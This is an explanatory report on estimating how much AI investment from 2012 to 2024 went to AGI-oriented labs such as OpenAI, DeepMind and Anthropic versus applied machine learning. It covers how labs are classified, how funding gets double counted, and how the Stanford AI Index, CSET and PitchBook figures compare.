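# How much AI spending went to AGI-oriented labs and how much to applied machine learning, 2012–2024

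## The claim behind the question and the quantities involved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though organisations define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A handful of companies have made building AGI their stated purpose. Most organisations that spent money on AI between 2012 and 2024 had narrower aims, such as ranking adverts, reading medical scans or steering cars. This is applied machine learning, which a company develops or buys for a particular product or task.

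Some critics hold that people who warned about AGI ended up drawing money into building it. Testing that claim requires knowing how much AI spending went to AGI-oriented labs and how much to applied machine learning, but no published source reports the split directly.

Both kinds of organisation relied on deep learning, which means training a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network takes an example, such as a photograph, and produces an answer. An algorithm then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After enough examples, the network can handle cases it has not seen before. The idea is decades old, but many companies took it up only after 2012, when AlexNet, a network that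 University of Toronto researchers trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Networks kept improving as developers gave them more data and more chips. Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age* quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that improvement predictable. Predictable improvement makes a large budget easier to defend, for an advertising business as much as for an AGI lab. Because the technique is shared, both budgets pay for the same chips and the same graduates, which makes them hard to tell apart.

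### Two explanations of the spending

The strongest fair version of the claim that warnings about AI contributed to AI spending doesn't depend on anyone having acted in bad faith. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that talk of human extinction is not a corporate publicity stunt, since the concern goes back decades, to long before OpenAI existed (testimony on openparliament.ca). A critic can accept this and still ask whether sincere warnings contributed to the spending.

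According to this argument, anyone warning that AGI could destroy humanity must first persuade listeners that AGI is possible and would be immensely powerful. In the 2000s and early 2010s, when the subject was close to taboo among AI researchers, worried people were among the most persistent in making that case, through papers, blogs and conferences. Some listeners were persuaded and decided to build AGI themselves, perhaps more safely than others would. Worried donors and investors then gave the new labs early funding, and worried researchers took jobs there. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes this case in full and adds that the movement built a recruiting pipeline for the labs' top research talent. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres goes further, arguing that without these people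 there would probably be no race to build AGI. Torres can cite Altman, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author of such warnings, with helping the London lab DeepMind raise money.

People inside the safety movement have made similar charges. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that staff at Anthropic, an AGI lab that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, significantly sped up AI development while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a broader claim in *The AGI Mythology*. It contends that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into computing infrastructure, and that arguments about extinction often have the same effect because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful.

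The claim's economic force comes from the idea that ordinary business would not have funded these labs as early as they were funded. One contributor to the online discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues that believers founded the labs against the profit incentive, when AGI research attracted little investor interest, and that business alone might have taken a few decades longer to get there. The contributor calls this a strong view, weakly held.

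The opposing claim is that companies were already buying deep learning because it was profitable. A search engine that predicts clicks slightly better can earn more from the pages it shows, so its owner has a reason to keep spending that doesn't depend on AGI. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* offers modest support for this claim. It reports that Google and Facebook maintain the two most popular software frameworks for AI research, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and that commercial demand for AI graduates had reached a record. It also says that many of the underlying ideas came from universities and public laboratories, which were neither AGI labs nor advertisers. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, another Effective Altruism Forum page, one writer sees a good argument that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement.

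Both sides are arguing about what would have happened without the cause in question. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which nobody warns about AGI and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI exists. Language models first appear as a dull feature of cloud services, and investment starts far more slowly, but companies still discover that larger models are profitable. The essay acknowledges that a story is not evidence. It shows how much the two claims can overlap, since its author accepts that the early labs accelerated progress and still expects that the profit motive would have produced the technology later. In *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter similarly grants that Yudkowsky may have helped bring OpenAI about but doubts that OpenAI's work was pivotal. The serious disagreement is therefore about how much extra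 money was invested and how many years sooner the technology arrived.

AGI-oriented labs are the organisations or units whose stated purpose is to build AGI. Their share of AI spending can test the claim about warnings only if belief in AGI moves money solely within those labs, which is a large assumption. On that assumption, if the labs accounted for 2 per cent of all AI spending from 2012 to 2024, warnings could have caused at most 2 per cent of it, and the commercial explanation would seem to cover nearly everything. If the labs accounted for 60 per cent, warnings could have caused most of the spending, though the share alone would not show that they did. The share also depends heavily on what is counted as lab spending and what is counted as AI spending.

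### Four things one can divide

Research and development (R&D) expense is what an organisation spends in a year on creating new knowledge and products. For an AI developer, it covers researchers' salaries, data, and rented computers for experiments and training. It comes closest to what most people mean by spending on AI development, but a large technology company usually publishes one R&D figure for everything it does, from phones to language models.

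Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over their useful lives as depreciation, and when researchers use the machines, part of that depreciation is included in R&D expense. Adding capex to R&D expense therefore counts some chips twice. Much of a data centre's work may also be unrelated to AI.

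Private investment is the money that privately held companies raise, mainly from venture capital and private equity funds. Start-ups often announce their funding rounds, so this is the easiest of the four quantities to collect. It excludes what companies such as Google and Meta spend from their own revenue. Much applied machine learning happens inside such companies, so independent AGI labs tend to make up a larger share of private investment than of total AI spending.

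Computing power is a physical measure that analysts often express in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would supply the same amount of computation. Counting chips avoids many of the difficulties of prices and accounting rules, but the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. For example, a chip that belongs to Microsoft may be training a model for OpenAI.

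### Money raised, money spent and the passage of time

A lab that closes a funding round in December may spend the money over the next three years, and it may spend more than it raised if it also has paying customers. Headline sums also combine money already paid with money only promised. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) collects public figures for three large deals. Its footnotes cite a filing in which Microsoft describes $13 billion of "total funding commitments" to OpenAI, and a press report that Google had agreed to invest "up to" $2 billion in Anthropic. Neither figure shows how much the lab had received by then or how much it had spent.

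A flow is an amount per period, such as dollars invested during 2023. A stock is an amount accumulated by a given date, such as all the chips a company owns at the end of 2024. The FTC report lists investments of $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic, for a total of $24.3 billion. When it published the report, the FTC described the three partnerships as involving more than $20 billion of cumulative investment. Microsoft's part goes back to 2019, so dividing the total by a single year's AI investment would give a large but meaningless share.

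Valuations can also be mistaken for spending. Lee, writing in ProMarket in 2026, notes that Amazon by then valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at more than $70 billion. The difference is an increase in the value of Amazon's stake, and none of it was spent on researchers or chips.

Yearly spending from 2012 to 2024 can be added up as long as both figures being compared cover the same years, but the total will mostly reflect the end of the period. If spending had doubled every year, 2023 and 2024 would make up three quarters of the thirteen-year total, and spending in 2014, when a few million dollars could decide whether a lab survived, would barely affect the total.

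### How one billion dollars becomes three

In a hypothetical case, an investor puts $1 billion into an AGI lab, and the lab pays the whole sum to a cloud company for computing time to train a model. The cloud company uses the payment to buy chips, though a real one would also pay for electricity and keep a margin. Three databases, each covering a different subject, then record the same money.

| Subject of the database | What it records | Amount |
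|---|---|---|
| Start-up funding | Private investment in the lab | $1 billion |
| Research budgets | R&D expense of the lab | $1 billion |
| Data-centre construction | Capex of the cloud company | $1 billion |

Each entry is correct, but adding the three together gives $3 billion of AI spending, even though the investor put in only $1 billion and the cloud company bought only one batch of chips. The entries may also fall in different years if the cloud company ordered its chips before the lab's payment arrived.

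Double counting can raise or lower the lab's share of spending. Suppose that other companies spent $3 billion on applied machine learning in the same year, and that this money appears only once. The lab's true share is $1 billion out of $4 billion, or 25 per cent. If an analyst includes all three entries for the lab's $1 billion in the total but credits only the funding round to the lab, its share falls to $1 billion out of $6 billion, or about 17 per cent. If the analyst credits all three entries to the lab, its share rises to $3 billion out of $6 billion, or 50 per cent. An analyst can avoid both errors by measuring every company at the same point in the chain, such as its own expenses.

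Real deals are more complicated because the investor and the cloud company are often the same firm. FTC staff found that in the partnerships they studied, the labs committed to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which the staff call circular spending. According to the public reports they compiled, Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion to Google's, more than the $2.55 billion Google had reportedly invested. Lee puts Anthropic's actual spending on Amazon's cloud in 2024 at $1.35 billion. The same money can appear as Amazon's investment, Anthropic's expense and Amazon's revenue, and then again as capex when Amazon expands its data centres. Axios' *Why the Big Tech's "circular funding" for AI could be the new* (2025) describes the same pattern at Nvidia and Microsoft and how it blurs the line between growth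 from demand and growth from circular financing.

Revenue figures give some idea of how widely totals can differ. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) calculates that businesses' AI purchases total between $63.2 billion and $72.5 billion worldwide, counting each dollar once and including only well-documented revenue. The research firm Gartner's headline figure for the AI market is $1.478 trillion. Much of that gap must come from different definitions of the market, so it doesn't measure double counting alone. Revenue also differs from investment.

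### Three ways to count the labs

The other choice is which organisations to include in the numerator. The narrow count includes only independent companies founded to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and DeepMind until Google bought it in 2014. The middle count adds units within larger companies from the date each adopted AGI as its goal. The wide count adds all other development of general-purpose AI models, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

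Whether a total includes DeepMind's budget depends on both the count and the quantity chosen. When Google bought DeepMind, the budget moved from the narrow count to the middle one, although the researchers' aim did not change. The budget also stopped appearing in private investment and became an unlabelled part of Google's R&D expense.

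## Which organisations count as AGI-oriented

Whether a budget belongs in the narrow, middle or wide count depends on whether the organisation was trying to build AGI, and from what date. The usual test is the organisation's stated purpose, which *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, also uses to identify AGI labs. Technology is a poor test because AGI labs and applied developers share it. A stated goal is usually public and has a date, but it is only evidence of intention, and for some organisations that evidence is weak.

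The most thorough attempt to apply this kind of test was the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched publications, project websites, the start-up database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub for every active AGI project, and found 72 in 37 countries. They left out projects that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, partly because deep learning was by then too large a field to survey and would have dominated the results.

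The number of projects is a poor measure of spending because the projects varied widely in size. Many had five people or fewer, and the largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Two of the four largest, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic neuroscience projects based in Lausanne. The survey includes them because it classifies a simulated brain as a form of AGI. The three counts exclude both because neither was a company or developed general-purpose AI models.

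### The independent labs

DeepMind is the earliest of these organisations. Google DeepMind says the lab started in 2010 with the aim of "building general AI systems". This is the company's own later account, so it is not the best evidence, but *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper about a different route to AGI, also describes DeepMind as an AGI developer. DeepMind therefore belongs in the narrow count from the start of the period until its sale to Google in January 2014.

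When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. Its charter, which makes AGI its explicit purpose, came in April 2018, so searching only for the term "AGI" could date OpenAI more than two years late. Private messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* support the earlier date. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman wrote "AI", not "AGI", but nobody could still beat Google to ordinary machine learning, which it had been using for years.

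Anthropic's start as an AGI-oriented lab is harder to date from its own statements. In its first funding announcement, in May 2021, it promised "more reliable, general AI systems". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he has described as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. That description amounts to AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that he expected powerful AI could arrive by 2027. The narrow count includes Anthropic from 2021 if labs are classified by what they say they are building, but not if they must use the term AGI.

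Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a mission to build AGI, according to Fortune. In China, the hedge fund High-Flyer announced an AGI research effort in April 2023 that became the company DeepSeek a few months later. DeepSeek belongs in the narrow count, but its money came from High-Flyer, not venture capitalists, so a total of private investment would miss most of it.

### Units inside larger companies

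O'Brien (2024), in the Associated Press article *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI*, reported that by April 2024 AGI was OpenAI's mission and a priority for the elite research wings of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. For those four companies, the middle count can include only the research wings, not the whole AI budget.

Google is the hardest case to classify. Google Brain, its main AI laboratory besides DeepMind, started in 2011 to explore how modern AI could improve Google's products. Google DeepMind credits Brain with machine-learning systems that rank search results and serve adverts, which are applied machine learning. But Brain researchers also invented the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, and built general-purpose language models such as BERT, LaMDA and PaLM. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that Brain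 had worked with DeepMind on AGI research, but excluded Brain as "not sufficiently focused on AGI".

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Brain's whole budget then enters the middle count at once, even if Google spent no extra money, so any rise in the AGI share between 2022 and 2024 is partly a result of the merger. The merged laboratory also forecasts weather and predicts protein structures, and the middle count treats this work as AGI spending because of who does it. The wide count is steadier because it includes Brain's general-purpose models from the start, but Google has not published the figures needed to separate those models from Brain's work on search and adverts.

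Facebook set up its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. The 2020 survey lists only one FAIR project, CommAI, as AGI research. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company, by then renamed Meta, would build general intelligence and bring FAIR closer to its product-focused generative AI group. Both groups belong in the middle count from that month, while Meta's advert-ranking systems still count as applied. Zuckerberg's reasons were at least partly commercial, since Fortune reports that "full general intelligence" was to power the company's next generation of products.

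The survey counts only one Microsoft group, Microsoft Research AI, which the company created in 2017. Maluuba, a Montréal company on the institute's 2017 list of AGI projects, is not on the 2020 list because Microsoft had bought and dissolved it. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI should be counted only under OpenAI.

Amazon put Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist for its Alexa voice assistant, in charge of an AGI team in 2023. The team's name is the main evidence that it was pursuing AGI, and its work included language models for Amazon's own products and cloud customers.

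Developers of self-driving cars, such as Waymo and Cruise, spent large sums in the same years, but all three counts exclude them because their goal is narrow, even though the engineering is extremely difficult. Uber had both a self-driving division and a separate research laboratory, Uber AI Labs. Only the laboratory counts, because the survey lists it as an AGI project. The survey excludes Salesforce, a business-software company whose chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI, because it found no sign that the company's AI project was working on it.

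The table applies these decisions to 2012–2024. Where a unit's purpose is known only from the 2020 survey, the starting date is approximate.

| Organisation or unit | Main evidence | Narrow count | Middle count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Founding aim, 2010 | Until January 2014 | Whole period | Whole period |
| OpenAI | Announcement, 2015; charter, 2018 | From December 2015 | From December 2015 | From December 2015 |
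| Anthropic | Funding announcement, 2021 | From 2021 | From 2021 | From 2021 |
| xAI | Founding mission, 2023 | From March 2023 | From March 2023 | From March 2023 |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer's announcement, 2023 | From 2023 | From 2023 | From 2023 |
| Microsoft Research AI | 2020 survey | No | From 2017 | From 2017 |
| Uber AI Labs | 2020 survey | No | From 2016 until it closed in 2020 | Same as middle |
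| Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab | 2020 survey | No | By 2020 | By 2020 |
| Google Brain | Merger with DeepMind, 2023 | No | From April 2023 | General-purpose models from about 2018; everything from April 2023 |
| Amazon's AGI team | Team name, 2023 | No | From 2023 | From 2023 |
| Facebook AI Research and Meta's generative AI group | Zuckerberg's announcement, 2024 | No | From January 2024; CommAI earlier | General-purpose models from about 2019; everything from January 2024 |
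| Cohere, a Canadian seller of language models | General-purpose models, without AGI as a stated purpose | No | No | From 2019 |
| Waymo and Cruise | Driverless cars | No | No | No |

### AGI and AI in company documents

Searching company documents for the term AGI is one way to check these judgements. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) describes a search of US securities filings from January 2023 to mid-October 2026 for five terms, including "AGI" and "superintelligence". The analysts counted a term only where a company was discussing its own business, such as its risks, products or spending. They found 29 companies, of which 21 first used the language after June 2025, so at most eight had used it by the end of 2024. Of 515 large companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports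 they filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI language.

The plain term "AI" spread through company documents much earlier. Mirova's *Quantifying a firm's AI engagement* summarises research by Lennart Ante and Aman Saggu on 3,395 Nasdaq-listed companies. From 2010 to 2015, between 7 and 11 annual reports a year mentioned AI, compared with 527 in 2022. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from some 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 19 per cent in 2022 and 51 per cent in 2024. The steepest rise came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so an AGI lab's product may have prompted many of these mentions, even though the companies did not adopt the lab's goal.

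Talk of AI has also increased on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* scores each call by how much and how favourably executives talk about AI. The share of public companies with unusually high scores rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Butters (2025), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Earnings Calls*, counted 241 S&P 500 companies that used the term “AI” on their calls for the last quarter of 2024.

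None of this measures spending. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that about 95 per cent of executives' sentences mentioning both AI and productivity concern future gains.

Filings could not replace the table either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies throughout the period and published no annual reports of this kind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has owned DeepMind since 2014, yet The Motley Fool found AGI language in no large company's annual report except Meta's, where it first appeared in January 2026, two years after Zuckerberg announced the goal. A classification based on annual reports would therefore miss DeepMind, the largest AGI unit inside any public company, and date Meta's too late. The searches do support the narrower conclusion that nearly all large companies explained their interest in AI to shareholders without mentioning AGI.

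### Companies with little AI behind the label

Labels are also unreliable on the applied side. For *The State of AI 2019 Divergence* (2019), the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies. The best-known result, reported in Cambridge Network's *New research identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’*, is that 40 per cent showed little evidence of AI. HEC Paris reports that only 1,580 of the companies, in 13 countries, fitted MMC's definition of AI. That is 56 per cent, so the share that failed was closer to 44 per cent.

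According to HEC Paris, many of the companies that failed did not actively advertise themselves as AI companies, so the failures were not always their own doing. They still had a motive to accept the label, since companies that carried it attracted between 15 and 50 per cent more funding than other technology firms. MMC also had an interest, because it had made 20 investments in AI companies in the previous two years, and a firm that sells its skill at picking real AI companies benefits if fake ones are common. Even so, it used a broad definition of AI, which covered any computer system that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence.

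Mislabelled start-ups inflate the applied total because almost none of them claims to be building AGI. Suppose a database records $100 million of AI investment, with $20 million, or 20 per cent, going to an AGI lab and $80 million to everyone else. If 40 per cent of that $80 million went to companies that used little AI, the true applied total is $48 million and the lab's share is 29 per cent. However, MMC counted companies rather than money, and its sample was European and from a single year, so its 40 per cent figure does not carry over directly to investment totals. The size of the error in any database depends on its rules for tagging companies.

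Some projects also use the AGI label but do little identifiable AGI work. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed these projects separately, including a checkers program and a software library for handling dates and times. Most were hobby projects on GitHub, so including them could distort a count of projects far more than an estimate of spending.

### Whether a stated purpose is good evidence

Some computer scientists suspect that companies talk about AGI to impress investors and recruits, because it is easy to claim great progress towards a vague goal (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) says that AGI guides both research roadmaps and marketing materials. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) argues that large efforts such as DeepMind have worked on AGI only "nominally", and that purely statistical methods are unlikely to reach it. Peter Voss leads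 a competing AGI project, and the complaint is largely about method, but a lab can sincerely spend its budget on pursuing AGI even if its approach fails.

Insincerity would also matter less to the claim about warnings than it seems. If an investor funds a company because its founder promised AGI, the idea of AGI led to that investment whether or not the founder believed the promise. Insincerity matters more at large companies, which may apply the term to budgets that executives would have approved anyway.

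The opposite error is to miss organisations that build general models without using the term AGI, as Cohere does and Google Brain did for years. Usage also changes over time. In 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", and Gizmodo describes an industry backing away from it while OpenAI talks about AI that can do research autonomously. This change in wording did not make OpenAI an applied company. The wide count partly solves this problem, but it also includes companies whose goals were openly commercial.

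Stated goals are also incomplete. Most corporate projects in the 2020 survey did not list profit as a goal, although Fitzgerald and colleagues presume that many seek it. A lab's budget can pay for both AGI research and a subscription business.

The best reason to think that statements of purpose are not all marketing is that some commit the organisation to giving something up. OpenAI's charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use, so the two companies needed to define AGI in their contract.

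OpenAI's founders also treated AGI as a real prospect in private, which suggests that the term was more than marketing. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever estimated that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". The founders fought that year over who would run the company. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a message in which Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

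The charter's promise is vague enough that OpenAI largely decides when it applies, and emails between founders may also contain salesmanship. The biggest problem is that the evidence is uneven. It is strongest for OpenAI, where a charter, a contract and private correspondence agree, and weakest for Amazon, where it consists of little more than the AGI team's name and a press report. A cautious analyst could reasonably calculate the middle count both with and without Amazon's team.

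## Investment databases: Stanford AI Index, CSET and PitchBook

The most widely quoted totals for AI investment come from databases of company deals. The Stanford AI Index is an annual report from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and PitchBook, a company that sells data on private markets, also publish their own figures.

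All three databases record money that investors put into companies or pay for ownership of them. None includes internal research budgets or capital expenditure, so all three miss what Google and Meta spent on AI from their own revenue. The databases are most useful for the narrow count, because independent labs usually have to raise money from outside. They can't be used for a middle count, and their applied totals leave out some of the largest users of applied machine learning.

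The distinction between outside and internal money is not always clear. *AI & ML VC Trends* (Hernandez, 2025), PitchBook's review of 2024, lists a $5.6 billion funding round for Waymo led by its parent company, Alphabet. None of the databases would have recorded the money if Alphabet had paid for the same work through its R&D budget.

### How each database finds companies and values deals

The analytics firm Quid supplies the AI Index's investment figures, and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) describes the method. Quid starts with profiles of more than 8 million public and private companies. It takes deal records from Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase. It then searches the companies' business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Its software groups companies whose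 descriptions use similar language, which helps to identify topics such as medicine or drones. For private investment, the AI Index includes only companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013.

Quid also sorts deals by type. In a private investment, a company raises money by selling newly issued shares or debt to selected investors. In a minority stake deal, a buyer acquires less than half of the existing ownership, and in a merger or acquisition it acquires more than half. Corporate investment is the sum of these three types and public offerings, in which companies sell shares on a stock exchange. Money paid for existing shares goes to their previous owners, who may spend it on anything, rather than to the company.

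The AI Index lists 3,526 private funding events in 2024, 207 of which had no disclosed size. Those 207 apparently add nothing to its total for private investment, because its average of $45.43 million per event equals that total divided by the other 3,319 events.

CSET's researchers searched company descriptions in the financial databases Crunchbase and Refinitiv for AI keywords and keyword combinations. The search found 5,300 companies in January 2020 (Mutis 2020, *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector*). To qualify, a company had to be privately held and for-profit, and either rely significantly on AI in its products or make hardware specifically for AI. The definition excludes Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft because their businesses are too varied for them to count as AI companies.

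CSET counts venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions, and it estimates a value for deals whose price is undisclosed. According to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024), which republishes the CSET series, the estimate is the median value of similar transactions. If five similar deals were worth $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $10 million and $84 million, a deal with an undisclosed price would enter the total at their median of $3 million, not their average of $20 million. Using the median prevents one giant deal from inflating every estimate, but it badly undervalues any giant deal whose price is undisclosed.

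These estimates typically make up around 40 per cent of the total, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). They probably lower the AGI labs' share, since the labs' largest rounds tend to be publicised and most undisclosed deals involve other companies. CSET also excludes grants, debt and crowdfunding, so a lab funded by donations, as OpenAI was when it was purely a non-profit, would not appear.

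PitchBook relies more on its analysts' judgement. They maintain a list of AI companies and assign each one to a segment, according to *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Overview* (Burke, 2024). Horizontal platforms are tools and models that customers in many industries can use. Vertical applications are products for a particular industry or purpose, such as healthcare or financial services. Autonomous machines are mainly robots and self-driving vehicles, and the semiconductor segment covers AI chips, sensors and companies that rent out processors. PitchBook includes only venture capital deals in its headline total and counts acquisitions and stock-market listings separately as "exits". Hernandez gives no rule for rounds of undisclosed size.

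All these methods count either all of a company's funding or none of it. If a drug developer uses machine learning and raises $100 million, a database can count all of it as AI investment even though $90 million pays for laboratories and clinical trials. This is a different problem from the mislabelled start-ups that MMC Ventures found, because the drug developer does use AI. Counting all of a company's funding inflates the applied total more than the AGI total, since an AGI lab spends nearly all its money on AI.

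The OECD defines a deal more narrowly in its AI investment series, which draws on the private-markets database Preqin. According to the methodological note *Preqin data*, the series excludes mergers and purchases of existing shares because that money passes from one investor to another and does not help a start-up develop. The same reasoning makes the AI Index's private investment figure a better measure of AI spending than its larger corporate investment figure.

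### The AI Index series from 2013 to 2024

Corporate investment in AI rose from $14.57 billion in 2013 to $252.33 billion in 2024, peaking at $360.73 billion in 2021. The table gives Kariuki's totals, plus private investment for the years where the published chart labels it.

| Year | Corporate investment ($ billion) | Of which private investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.57 | Not labelled |
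| 2014 | 19.04 | Not labelled |
| 2015 | 25.43 | Not labelled |
| 2016 | 33.82 | Not labelled |
| 2017 | 53.72 | 25.72 |
| 2018 | 79.62 | 43.10 |
| 2019 | 103.27 | 58.18 |
| 2020 | 221.87 | 73.79 |
| 2021 | 360.73 | 145.40 |
| 2022 | 253.25 | 113.01 |
| 2023 | 201.00 | 104.34 |
| 2024 | 252.33 | 150.79 |

Investment over the twelve years totals about $1.62 trillion. The last five years account for 80 per cent of it, and the first four for less than 6 per cent. An AGI share calculated for the whole period would therefore mostly reflect investment after 2019.

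The mix of deals also varies from year to year. Private investment made up 60 per cent of the total in 2024 but only 33 per cent in 2020, when purchases of minority stakes came to $88.19 billion. In 2021 mergers and acquisitions came to $175.36 billion, more than all private investment. A lab that raised the same amount in each of these years could see its share of corporate investment rise or fall because other companies were being acquired.

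### Why the figures for 2019 differ

All three databases cover 2019, so their figures for that year can be compared directly. CSET's 2020 report *Tracking AI Investment* found nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment, including acquisitions. Burke reports $60.5 billion of venture capital, and Quid reports $58.18 billion of private investment.

| Database and version | What it counts | 2019 total |
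|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2020 | Venture capital, private equity and acquisitions with disclosed values | Nearly $40 billion |
| CSET, 2020, ten leading countries | The same, plus estimates for undisclosed deals | $68.7 billion |
| PitchBook, April 2024 | Venture capital | $60.5 billion |
| AI Index, 2025 edition | Private investment | $58.18 billion |
| AI Index, 2025 edition | All corporate investment | $103.27 billion |

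CSET's disclosed figure is the lowest even though it includes acquisitions, which PitchBook's venture total excludes. Removing acquisitions from CSET's figure would widen the gap between the two, so the difference in deal types cannot explain why CSET's figure is lowest.

Undisclosed prices explain part of it. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, an article adapted from the CSET report, gives disclosed and estimated totals for the ten countries with the most disclosed investment. The disclosed totals add up to $38.2 billion and the estimates to $68.7 billion. Most of the difference comes from the United States, where $25.2 billion was disclosed and the estimate is $47.5 billion. In China the estimate is only about a third higher than the disclosed amount.

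The databases also differ in how many companies they treat as AI companies. CSET found just over 3,100 transactions in 2019, whereas PitchBook counted 6,811 deals even though it excluded acquisitions. PitchBook must therefore have a longer list of companies, better records of their deals, or both.

The age of the figures may matter even more. CSET took its data at the turn of 2020, before later disclosures and additions to the databases, while the PitchBook figure dates from 2024 and the AI Index figure from 2025. Stanford HAI reported in the Index's 2021 edition that total investment rose 40 per cent in 2020 to $67.9 billion, which implies about $48.5 billion for 2019. That is less than half the $103.27 billion in the 2025 edition and roughly agrees with CSET's figure, which is of similar age.

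The latest figures for PitchBook's venture capital and Quid's private investment also agree fairly well. For each year from 2020 to 2024, Hernandez's total is within 14 per cent of Kariuki's. Some of this agreement may be luck, because their definitions differ, and both are exposed to the same announcements and errors. The agreement still suggests that AI companies raised about $140 billion to $150 billion in outside funding in 2024. How to divide that money is much less certain.

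### The closest available split

None of the three databases has a category for AGI. The nearest equivalent in the AI Index is a focus area called "AI infrastructure/research/governance", which received $37.3 billion in 2024, about 25 per cent of that year's $150.8 billion in private investment. Kariuki attributes its size to large investments in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The AI Index also reports that generative AI companies raised $33.9 billion in 2024, or 22.5 per cent of private AI investment. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content. The $33.9 billion cannot be added to the previous figure, because both could include OpenAI.

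| Numerator in 2024 | Amount | Share of private investment | Share of all corporate investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, research and governance | $37.3 billion | 25% | 15% |
| Generative AI | $33.9 billion | 22.5% | 13% |

The share in the first row falls from 25 to 15 per cent only because the denominator is larger. Corporate investment includes another $101.5 billion of acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, while the amount the labs received stays the same. The lower figure is also a poor comparison because it compares new money for one group of companies with a total that includes payments to the former owners of other companies.

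Even the 25 per cent is not an AGI share, because the focus area's name covers companies that supply computing infrastructure or help customers govern their AI systems, and these need not be trying to build AGI. The category also excludes the AGI units inside Google, Meta and Amazon, which did not raise money from outside. If Quid put every independent AGI lab in this category, the narrow count's share of private investment in 2024 was at most roughly 25 per cent. If Quid filed any of those labs elsewhere, the share could be higher.

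The denominator is also uncertain, because the 25 focus areas add up to only $123.8 billion, leaving $27 billion of private investment outside all of them. Kariuki does not explain the gap. It may arise because Quid maps only the 7,000 most relevant companies when a search returns more. If the unclassified money is distributed like the rest, the leading category's share is closer to 30 per cent than 25.

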